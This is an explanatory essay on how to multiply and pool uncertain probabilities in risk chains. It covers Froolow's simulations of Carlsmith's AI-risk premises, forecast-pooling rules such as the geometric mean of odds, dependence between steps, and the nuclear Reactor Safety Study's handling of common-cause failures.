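In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses about each factor as certain. In their simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises around a given star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then practically zero. They also ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats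 this many times, and the galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs.

The average in this example is still 100 civilizations, because the draws are independent. But a few combinations of high factors give thousands, while half of all combinations give fewer than about nine.

Sandberg and colleagues then applied the method to the Drake equation in two ways. They first picked a published estimate at random for each factor, and later replaced the published estimates with their own judgment of what scientists know.

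| Source of the values | Mean N | Median N | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| The researchers' own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

N is an expected number, so a value far below 1 means the galaxy probably has no detectable civilizations. Most of the spread in the second row comes from one factor, how easily life begins, which "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the paper found a 41% chance that N is below 1.

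Scott Alexander illustrates the result with a God who flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as uncorrelated in their main calculation. They test two possible sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and find that the effect is modest.

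### Froolow's 5,000 chains

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay by a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applies this method to Carlsmith's chain. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow removed Carlsmith's first premise by asking people to assume that someone invents AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to separate accidents from deliberate misuse.

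| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
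| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The direct estimates are again higher than the products, though by much less than in the superforecasters' survey.

Froolow then simulated 5,000 chains, choosing one respondent's answer at random for each step. One chain might combine a pessimist's view of alignment with an optimist's view of whether people could contain the AI. The risk was below 3% in about half of the chains and 50% or more in around 5% of them.

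Multiplying a chain of probabilities tends to produce a low risk estimate because a high answer can't make up for a low one. If a typical answer is 60%, replacing it with 10% divides the product by six, while replacing it with 100% multiplies it by only about 1.7.

The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the *geometric mean of odds* of the 5,000 results. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. To calculate this mean, we multiply the odds together, take the root (the square root for two probabilities, the cube root for three, and so on), and convert the answer back into a probability. The simple mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

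Neither number is evidence that uncertainty lowers the risk. A commenter on the essay pointed out that when a computer draws the steps independently, the simple mean of the chains must approach the product of the steps' simple means. Froolow checked this and got 9.7%. The table's 18.7% is higher only because it uses the geometric mean of odds for each step. For instance, answers of 50% and 99% have a simple mean of 74.5% but a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 91%. So the fall from 18.7% to 9.7% comes from averaging the answers differently, and the fall from 9.7% to 1.6% comes from averaging the chains differently.

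The headline figure also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

### A number of civilizations and a probability of catastrophe

The Drake equation gives a number of civilizations, and the Fermi paradox is about whether that number is zero, which a mean of 27 million doesn't settle. An AI risk chain instead gives the probability of a single yes-or-no event, and for a bet on such an event, only the mean of an uncertain probability matters.

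This follows from the law of total probability. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 33%, or 18%. The commenter who gave this example also found a contradiction in Froolow's results. The simulation gives a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall chance of catastrophe, so it can't be 1.6%.

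The two problems differ because a galaxy contains billions of stars. In the nine-factor example, an average of 100 civilizations makes an empty galaxy almost impossible. Doubling the chance of life per star barely changes that, but dividing it by 1,000 leaves an expected 0.1 civilizations and about a 90% chance of an empty galaxy. Errors in the two directions therefore don't cancel out, as they do when estimating the probability of a single catastrophe.

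An AI risk estimate would behave like the Drake equation if it covered many attempts with the same unknown chance of disaster. In the earlier example of 20 developers who each have an independent 3% chance of deploying an AI that takes power, there is a 46% chance that at least one does. Now suppose the 3% is an average of two possibilities, with a 10% chance that each developer's risk is 30% and a 90% chance that it is zero. The chance that at least one developer deploys such an AI is then only 10%.

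### The two coins

Another commenter tested the geometric mean with a bet. You flip a fair coin and a biased one, and win only if both land heads. The biased coin lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think these are equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%.

The simple mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. Someone then offers to pay you $80 if you win, provided you pay them $20 if you lose. The bet is worth taking if your chance of winning is above 20%, so you would accept it using the simple mean but decline it using the geometric mean of odds. The simple mean is right, because over many such games with new pairs of coins, you would win a quarter of the time and make $5 per game on average.

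Froolow replied that either average could be defended and weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, but thought the distribution mattered more than any single summary. If the risk is either very low or very high, a plan designed for the average might suit neither case. Funders should therefore spend more on finding out which it is.

Froolow compares this to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. You then learn that a bad electrician wired some houses in the neighborhood, and that those have a 50% chance of fire each year while the others have a 1% chance. The average for your house may still be 10%, but now it is worth finding out who wired it. You can also learn more from a fire. If the average is 10%, a house that has just had a fire has about a 92% chance of being badly wired, so its risk for the next year rises to about 46%. If every house had exactly a 10% risk,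 one fire would not change your estimate for the next year.

This is a good reason to report a distribution, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability for a bet. The survey also may not show the distribution Froolow wants, because it records the same 50% for two kinds of uncertainty. One respondent might say 50% because they think alignment depends on something like a coin flip in 2040. Another might say it because they think alignment is already either very easy or almost impossible, and don't know which. Research could resolve only the second respondent's uncertainty.

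The lean toward low-risk worlds also comes partly from listing steps to catastrophe. A commenter predicted that the same analysis would give much higher probabilities of catastrophe if it listed things that must go right instead. If survival requires three conditions, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance, independently of the others, survival has less than a 1% chance in half of the cases. Someone could then use the same kind of evidence that Froolow used for optimism to argue that we may well live in a doomed world.

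### Three uncertain steps

Consider a chain of three steps in which each step's probability is either 10% or 90%, with equal chance. What happens to the product depends on whether the three values vary separately or together:

| How the values vary | Possible products | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty: each step is exactly 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Each step's value varies independently | 0.1%, 0.9%, 8.1% or 72.9% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
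| One draw sets all three values | 0.1% or 72.9% | 36.5% | 4.9% |
| Two steps always have opposite values, and the third varies independently | 0.9% or 8.1% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

In the second row, the product is below 1% half of the time, but its mean is 12.5%, the same as with no uncertainty. The one case in eight where all three steps are at 90% accounts for 9.1 of those 12.5 percentage points.

When one draw sets all three values, the mean almost triples, and the worst case happens half the time instead of an eighth. For two steps, the mean product is the product of the means plus the covariance of the two uncertain probabilities. The same rule applies to the premises themselves. Uncertainty can also lower the mean if whatever makes one step likely makes another unlikely, as the last row shows.

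When uncertainty is shared rather than independent, the geometric mean of odds rises only from 3.2% to 4.9%, while the probability to bet on rises from 12.5% to 36.5%.

A forecaster can get the 36.5% without a simulation by conditioning each step on the earlier ones, as in the hard-or-easy alignment example. The three steps then have probabilities of 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to the same figure.

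The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's numbers, whose product is 5.1%. Suppose the four steps he puts at 65% or 40% could each be 30% higher or lower in relative terms, so that 40% could be 28% or 52%. If the errors are independent, the mean stays at 5.1%. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product is either 14.7% or 1.2%, and the mean is 8.0%. The 8.0% figure would be a correction only if Carlsmith had entered an average for each step without considering what the earlier steps imply about the later ones.

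### Correlated steps and the order of events

Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. For example, if the easiest way to build AGI were to copy a human brain, alignment might also be easier, because the AI would start with human values. A simulation would then have to make its result for alignment depend on how AGI was invented. Froolow tried to include this dependence but concluded that doing so needed a better statistician.

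The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain. More of the correlations were positive than negative, and most involved the question about alignment. Froolow thought the correlations were too weak to overturn the main conclusion, although keeping each respondent's answers together raised the simple mean to about 17%.

In a follow-up essay, Froolow examined a different assumption, that the order of events doesn't matter. Carlsmith's chain doesn't include dates, so it can't show whether researchers would solve alignment before an AI catastrophe would have happened. Froolow simulated a race between an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war, running it thousands of times with dates drawn from the survey. Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed to isolate the effect of timing.

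The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The respondents' median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. About a fifth of the respondents expected the solution to come first. The simulation included those cases, whereas a calculation using only the medians would assume that the solution always comes too late.

Here uncertainty does change the average, because which event comes first isn't a linear function of the dates. If a catastrophe would come in 2055 and the solution is equally likely to come in 2050 or 2070, the solution's average date is 2060, which is too late, but it has a 50% chance of arriving in time.

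The size of the fall is uncertain. Part of it comes from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. The model also assumes that alignment is solved all at once and that solving it removes the risk completely. Faster AI progress could bring forward both the solution and the catastrophe. If so, drawing their dates independently would pair some early solutions with late catastrophes that wouldn't occur together, which could overstate the chance of solving alignment in time.

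### How recent models handle dependence

The most detailed recent simulations concern cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack for SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. They estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They model the chance of success as a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code.

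Nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity in the model of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the other models, the estimates came from a language model playing five different experts.

They deal with dependence in three ways. They ask for the probability of each step given the previous one. They also make the estimates conditional on an AI system's score on a test of hacking ability, since a more capable AI would help with many steps at once. Finally, each round of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert, unlike Froolow's chains, which combine one person's optimism with another's pessimism.

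Some dependence between the steps remains, because an expert might think that AI either helps attackers at every step or barely helps at all. If the computer draws each step's probability separately from that expert's ranges, most rounds will have AI helping at some steps and barely helping at others.

Conditioning each step on only the previous one can also give the wrong product. It gives the right one if an attacker can complete a step only after completing all the earlier ones, because success at the latest step then implies success at the rest. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on only the previous step makes no difference to the overall chance of success because an attack needs every step, but needing every step doesn't guarantee this. In the hard-or-easy alignment example, all three premises were also necessary, and conditioning on only the previous one gave 23% instead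 of 26%.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes the general method and lists the independence assumptions it still makes. For example, more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to work, but the models leave out this connection. If the number of attempts is equally likely to be 100 or 300, and the chance of success per attempt is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the average number of successful attacks is four when the two quantities vary independently and five when more attempts always go with a higher chance of success.

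The models also treat alternative routes to the same goal as independent, but this can make the estimate too high rather than too low. If the same weakness in a company's defenses opens several routes, the chance that at least one works is lower than the models' formula gives.

The ransomware results show how far a mean can be from a typical value. In the human experts' estimates, the mean annual loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated losses. An insurer that charged customers only the median loss would eventually run out of money.

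#### Copulas and missing data

When modelers suspect that quantities move together but can't say why, they can use a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. It sets how closely the quantities move together without changing the distribution of each one. In the three-step example, one copula would give the independent result of 12.5%, another the shared result of 36.5%, and others values in between.

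*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists copulas among the tools for estimating AI risk, and Perrier (2025) proposes combining them with Monte Carlo simulation. SaferAI's cyber models don't use copulas. Murray and colleagues prefer to add the shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, to the model, which makes the reason for the dependence visible.

A copula also requires an estimate of how strong the dependence is, and there is little evidence to base one on. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes the same problem for a much smaller risk. It treats a company that sells software with a capped amount of AI use as an insurer, because the company bears the risk that its customers' use will cost more than expected. A fault in one AI model could raise the company's costs for every customer at once. Copulas can represent such a shock, but there are too few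 past losses to show how strongly the costs would move together. The paper suggests estimating this from similar events, such as cloud outages, but there is no comparable record for existential catastrophes.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that the step-by-step method suits cyberattacks because the field has a standard list of attack steps and decades of data. For loss of control over AI, the paper uses a different method, which maps who is supposed to control what and identifies ways that control could become unsafe. This second method can reveal shared weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a probability.

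A forecaster who still wants a probability can run the simulation twice, once with every step varying independently and once with all of them rising and falling together. With the ranges I gave Carlsmith's four steps above, the choice between them matters less than many of his individual estimates. For example, raising the probability of his fifth premise from 40% to 65% would have a slightly larger effect than moving from fully independent errors to fully shared ones.

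## How should several forecasters' step probabilities be combined?

When several people give probabilities for the steps of the same chain, it is usually best to multiply each person's probabilities together before combining the results across people. Combining the answers to each step first discards the information about which answers came from the same person, and this can change the result more than tenfold.

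A commenter on Froolow's essay illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives 10% to each of six steps, and Bjorn gives 99% to each. Aida's steps multiply to one in a million and Bjorn's to about 94%. If we trust them equally, we can pool their numbers with a simple average or with the geometric mean of odds, and we can apply either rule to their totals or to each step:

| Pooling rule | Pool the totals | Pool each step, then multiply |
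|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 21% |

For Aida and Bjorn, pooling the probabilities for each step before multiplying gives a lower result than pooling their final probabilities if the method is a simple average, but a higher result if it is the geometric mean of odds. On a single step, Bjorn's odds of 99 to 1 in favor are more extreme than Aida's 9 to 1 against, so the geometric mean gives a probability of 77%. On the whole chain, Aida's odds of a million to one against are far more extreme than Bjorn's 16 to 1 in favor, so the geometric mean gives a low probability.

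### Why do they disagree?

Averaging the totals makes sense if either Aida or Bjorn has the right picture of AI, and we don't know which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 94% and a 50% chance that it is practically zero.

Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities at each step makes sense if a separate coin flip decides who is right about each one. There would then be a 78% chance that Bjorn is right about two, three or four of the six steps and Aida is right about the others. That split is hard to believe when the same forecaster gives the higher probability at every step.

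The 2.6% figure also doesn't account for what we would learn as the steps come true. Each one that does should make us trust the more worried forecaster more, as in the earlier example of the skeptic and the pessimist. After the first step, our confidence in Bjorn's view rises from 50% to 91%. The conditional probabilities for the six steps are therefore 54.5%, 91%, 98% and then about 99% for each of the last three, which multiply to 47%.

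We may not know which kind of disagreement this is. But even a 10% chance that one forecaster is right about every step, with a separate coin flip deciding who is right at each step otherwise, raises the total from 2.6% to about 7% (0.1 × 47% + 0.9 × 2.6%).

The geometric mean of odds treats each forecast as a measurement of how strongly the evidence points one way or the other, and takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. It doesn't represent a bet on which forecaster is right. Froolow preferred its answer of 0.4% because the simple average of 47% would hardly change if Aida had said 1% instead of one in a million. That isn't a defect if we think Bjorn has an even chance of being right, because nearly all of the average comes from his forecast in either case.

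Real disagreements can be almost as wide. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. With equal weight on the two groups, the simple average is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%.

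### Averaging and independence

Averaging whole chains makes the steps dependent, even though Aida and Bjorn both treat them as independent. Their average probability for each step is 54.5%, so if the steps were independent, the probability that the first two both happen would be 54.5% × 54.5%, or 29.7%. Averaging their probabilities that both happen gives 49.5% instead.

Robert Laddaga considered this a serious defect in 1977. He argued that people usually have theoretical reasons for regarding events as independent, so a pooled opinion should preserve any independence that everyone accepts. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, notes that people have often recommended this requirement.

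The requirement turns out to be very costly. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, consider a group that assigns probabilities to three or more mutually exclusive possibilities, under two conditions:

- If everyone gives a possibility a probability of zero, the group does too.
- The group's probability for a possibility depends only on what its members gave that possibility.

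They show that the only rules meeting both conditions are weighted averages. If the rule must also preserve independence, it has to give all the weight to one forecaster.

Lehrer and Wagner therefore drop the requirement to preserve independence. They think independence is often a coincidence of the numbers. Suppose someone gives four racehorses chances of winning of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. "The first or second horse wins" has a probability of 2/3, and "the second or third horse wins" has a probability of 1/3. Both are true only if the second horse wins, which has a probability of 2/9, or 2/3 × 1/3. The two claims are therefore independent, but that wouldn't matter to someone betting on the race. Genest and Wagner (1987) also argue against the requirement in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*.

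Lehrer and Wagner concede that independence can matter, for instance in repeated trials. The steps of a risk chain are also more meaningful than odd combinations of racehorses. But in the case of Aida and Bjorn, the dependence between steps in the average is a reasonable result of not knowing whom to believe. It has the same source as the dependence in the hard-or-easy alignment example.

Averaging whole chains can also create false dependence between steps. Suppose Aida and Bjorn disagree about computer chips for one reason and about international politics for another, and being right about chips doesn't make either of them more likely to be right about politics. Averaging each step separately is then better, because the correct answer might combine Aida's view of one with Bjorn's view of the other.

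### What geometric pooling does well

Geometric pooling can recover evidence that averaging loses. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*, two people start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees that the first toss landed heads, and the other sees that the second landed tails. Together, their evidence establishes that the sequence was heads then tails. The geometric pool of their updated probabilities gives that sequence 100%, but the simple average gives it only a third and gives the rest to two sequences that one or the other person has ruled out.

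Pettigrew and Weisberg don't think this example settles the matter, because other rules also get it right and it would be easier for the two people to tell each other what they saw. When people instead share their opinions about how biased a coin is, geometric pooling gets the direction of the evidence right but understates its strength. If one person has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 in another 100, the pooled opinion is that of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they have seen 100 heads in 200.

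In these examples, people start from the same opinions and see different evidence. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report were closer to the opposite, since they all read the same arguments but judged them differently.

Another rule, *upco*, multiplies people's odds without taking a root. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) shows that upco is the only standard rule under which the order doesn't matter when we consult people one after another and let each answer affect our opinions on other questions. But upco combines two forecasts of 20% into about 6%, because it treats each as separate evidence against the event. If both forecasters relied on the same evidence, upco counts it twice.

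Geometric pooling also depends on how we list the possible outcomes. If we list only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", Aida and Bjorn's pooled risk is 0.4%. If we list each step at which the chain could break, plus the outcome in which it never breaks, the risk is 0.7%. If we list all 64 combinations of true and false steps, it is 21%, the same as pooling each step and multiplying. The simple average is 47% with any of the three lists.

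### Sevilla's case for the geometric mean of odds

The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts, partly because it has performed well in practice. He cites a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues in which about 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the simple average and the median.

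A reader then tested the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives each rule's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Pooling rule | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
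| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Simple average | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The geometric mean of odds did best of these three, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average instead. It points out that the geometric mean of odds gives more extreme answers than the simple average, and that the forecasters in these data were underconfident, so any rule that made their forecasts more extreme would have looked good. Sevilla responded by adjusting how extreme each rule's answers were until it performed best on the Metaculus questions. The adjusted rules tied on the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds did slightly better on a score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. He acknowledges that he chose the adjustments after seeing the results.

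Sevilla's theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters give 10% and 50%, and agree that a new discovery triples the odds. They can update to 25% and 75% and then pool to get 50%, or pool first to get 25% and then update to 50%. With the simple average, updating first also gives 50%, but pooling first gives 30%, which becomes 56% after the update.

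His critic replies that this consistency can be a fault, because new evidence should shift our trust toward the forecaster who expected it more. In a risk chain this shift is large, as with Aida and Bjorn after the first step.

Sevilla also wants the pooled forecast to respond to confident experts. If one person says 10% and another says 0.1%, the simple average is about 5%. If the second person says 0.01% instead, the average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. The difference matters if the second person knows something the first doesn't.

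He makes an exception for forecasts from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, for which he recommends the simple average. At most one such model can be right, so each forecast should be weighted by the probability that its model is the right one. He would use the geometric mean of odds for people who have already weighed each other's arguments. By this advice, the choice for AI risk depends on whether the forecasters are giving balanced judgments or working out what follows from incompatible assumptions, and Aida and Bjorn seem much more like the second kind.

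### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, who worked on "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" with Sandberg and Drexler, often prefers the simple average when the probability will guide a decision. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. One expert gives the second option a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. Its expected value is about 25 under the simple average, which makes it the better choice, but about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, which favors the certain 10.

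Now suppose the second expert says one in a billion. By the geometric mean of odds, the risky option wouldn't be worth taking even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord finds this crazy, since the first expert still gives it a 10% chance of paying off. If the second expert says exactly zero, the combined odds are also zero, so no prize would be large enough to justify the risky option.

The simple average has a similar weakness in the other direction. If one member of a panel of ten says 90%, the average is at least 9%, even if the other nine say 0%. Anyone who averages extreme forecasts therefore needs to choose the panel carefully.

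Ord also gives an example where averaging the probabilities first gives the wrong answer. Two experts put an institution's chance of failing each year at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of 10 years and 1,000 years. The average probability is about 5%, which implies about 20 years. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 and 1,000, or 505 years. He advises working out the consequences of each expert's view before averaging. For a risk chain, that means multiplying each person's step probabilities together before pooling the results.

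Another of his examples shows that no formula can always give the right answer. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can have the king, so the third player is certain to win. The two forecasts of 50% should combine to 100% here, but in most other situations they should stay at 50%. We can't tell which is right without knowing where the forecasts came from.

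In *Opinion Pooling*, their survey of the field, Elkin and Pettigrew similarly conclude that no single strategy suits every occasion. They discuss, among other approaches, reporting a range instead of a single number. For Aida and Bjorn, the range would be 0.0001% to 94%, which describes their disagreement accurately but gives little help with a decision.

### Correlations in the survey answers

Froolow's simulation chose a respondent at random for each step, as if Aida answered some questions and Bjorn the others. A commenter suggested comparing the results with those from chains that each used only one person's answers. If people's answers to different questions were unrelated, the two sets of results would differ only by chance.

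| Source of each chain | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen respondent for each step | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| The same respondent for every step | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Shuffling cut the simple mean from 17% to 10%. The comparison isn't exact, because some respondents skipped questions and the two methods handle missing answers differently. Still, the difference is large for anyone who wants a probability to act on.

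The reviews of Carlsmith's report also provide some evidence. A blogger who posts as AronT calculated the correlations between the reviewers' log odds for the six premises, and 13 of the 15 pairs of premises had positive correlations. If each pair were equally likely to come out positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of getting 13 or more positive correlations would be only 0.4%.

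AronT says we should put almost no trust in this figure. There were only about ten reviewers, and the 15 correlations aren't independent, since each premise appears in five of them. AronT left out one anonymous reviewer, had to divide Soares's estimates among more steps than Soares had used, and admits that the result might not have appeared in the post if it had pointed the other way.

Even a reliable correlation between people's answers would have two possible explanations. AronT suggests that a few broad beliefs affect people's answers on several premises. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in AI progress will probably think both that alignment is hard and that people will fail to contain a dangerous system. In that case, the answers reflect a possible common cause in the world. The other explanation is that some people may be more optimistic than others, or more willing to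 write down high numbers.

Suppose we ask 100 people how likely it is to rain in Paris tomorrow and how likely a train in Peru is to be late. Gloomy people may give higher numbers to both, so the answers would be correlated even though rain in Paris wouldn't delay the train.

Premises can also be strongly dependent when forecasters' answers show no correlation. In the earlier example, this would happen if every forecaster thought alignment was equally likely to be hard or easy and gave each premise a marginal probability of 50%. Their answers would show no correlation because they would all be the same.

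To decide how much to correct a product of step probabilities, we need to know whether a forecaster who proved right about one premise would deserve more trust on the next. A table of correlations between respondents doesn't show this. If the forecaster would deserve more trust, we should keep each person's answers together. If the correlation comes only from temperament, shuffling answers between people does less harm, though it would be better to correct the biased answers.

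### The superforecasters' medians

The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's six premises gave an overall probability of 1%, about five times the product of their medians. The first premise, advanced AI by 2070, can't explain the gap. Their medians for the other five were 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.26%, so even if the first premise were certain, the product would be only about a quarter of their overall figure.

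For one person, this would be a contradiction, but a group's medians don't have to multiply to its median total. Here is an example with three people and two steps:

| Forecaster | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Each forecaster's total equals the product of their own two step probabilities. But the medians for the two steps multiply to 4%, while the median total is 18%, more than four times as high.

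If the forecasters differed only in how optimistic they were, the same person would be in the middle on every step and on the total, so the product of the median step probabilities would equal the median total. The superforecasters' gap therefore means that different people were pessimistic about different steps, or that some people's overall estimates didn't match the product of their own step probabilities, or both. The published medians don't show which of these happened.

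Good Judgment's method of collecting the forecasts makes the figures even harder to interpret. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecasters first worked alone. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added their judgments. The published figures are medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023, so they differ from the medians of the individual reviews. Discussion may well have improved the forecasts, but it also means we can't reconstruct the final medians from the individual chains.

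### Collecting and pooling the numbers

Anyone running a survey of this kind should ask each person for the probability of each step, conditional on the earlier ones, and for a direct estimate of the overall probability. They should then multiply each person's steps and show that person both figures. If someone's steps multiply to 2% but their direct estimate is 10%, they can reconsider. This has to happen before anyone reduces the answers to medians.

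The survey should publish each person's answers as a linked set, without names if necessary, so that readers can compare shuffled and unshuffled chains. Shuffling 42 complete sets of answers to six questions produces more than five billion possible chains, but those chains contain no more evidence than the original 42 sets.

The best reason to pool individual steps first is that different people are experts on different steps. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a question of ethics, and is less inclined to defer to superforecasters on it. If we keep their medians for the first five premises but use his 95% for the sixth instead of their 40%, the product rises from 0.2% to 0.5%. Anyone who combines numbers this way has to check that each expert is imagining the same earlier steps. An ethicist who pictures AI systems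 with humane values taking over will give a different answer from one who pictures the kind of AI that would make the first five premises true.

The simple average is the better way to combine the forecasters' totals if they hold conflicting views of AI and the result will guide a decision. If they have discussed the evidence and are giving balanced judgments, there is a reasonable case for the geometric mean of odds. When the two rules give very different answers, as with 10% and 1.7% in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the survey report should include both, along with the individual totals.

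## How do engineers estimate failures that share a cause?

Engineers estimate the chance that one cause makes several parts fail together, then add the much smaller chance that the parts all fail separately. They need this method because safe machines rely on backups, such as a second pump that starts if the first one breaks. If the same fire, flood or design mistake can disable every backup, multiplying the parts' individual failure probabilities makes the machine look far safer than it is.

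In lecture slides on nuclear safety, Zio (2025) distinguishes these common-cause failures from *cascading failures*, in which one part's failure puts extra load on the others. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern US and Canada was a cascade. In the earlier example of the two actors, tainted food is a common cause, and an infection passing from one actor to the other would be a cascade.

### The Reactor Safety Study

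The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first large estimate of this kind in October 1975. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) estimated the probability of a reactor core melting. There was no record of such accidents to count, so Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, a government official, led a three-year, $3 million project to calculate the number, according to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that Rasmussen planned to work out the probabilities of countless chains of component failures and combine them.

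The team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with one system's failure and works backward to the components that could have caused it. Every path through an event tree that ends in a meltdown is a risk chain, and its probabilities must be conditional for the same reason as those in Carlsmith's chain.

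If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1% chance, its probability is one in a million. Independence also lets engineers learn from small failures before a large one happens, as Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) describe in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the NRC's outside review of the study. In 10,000 trials, each of the three failures would occur about 100 times, while the accident would have only a 1% chance of occurring. A common cause can remove this warning, because all three systems may fail the first time it appears.

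Rasmussen's team had too little data to measure joint failures directly, so they calculated a low and a high figure and took the geometric mean, the square root of their product. One calculation was for three neighboring control rods, which slide into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts.

| Assumption about the three rods | Chance that all three fail |
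|---|---|
| They fail independently | 1 in a trillion |
| When one fails, all three fail 1% of the time | 1 in a million |
| Geometric mean of the two figures (the team's answer) | 1 in a billion |
| Simple average of the two figures | 1 in 2 million |

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The low figure was absurd, and nobody had reason to think the true value lay halfway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. If we think the two assumptions are equally likely, the law of total probability gives the simple average of the two figures, which is 500 times the team's answer. The geometric mean has the same weakness here as it had with Aida and Bjorn.

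The committee preferred an estimate based on experience. During a test in Germany, operators had found the whole emergency shutdown system of a US-designed reactor out of order. That was one failure in 659 years of reactor operation. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was about 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

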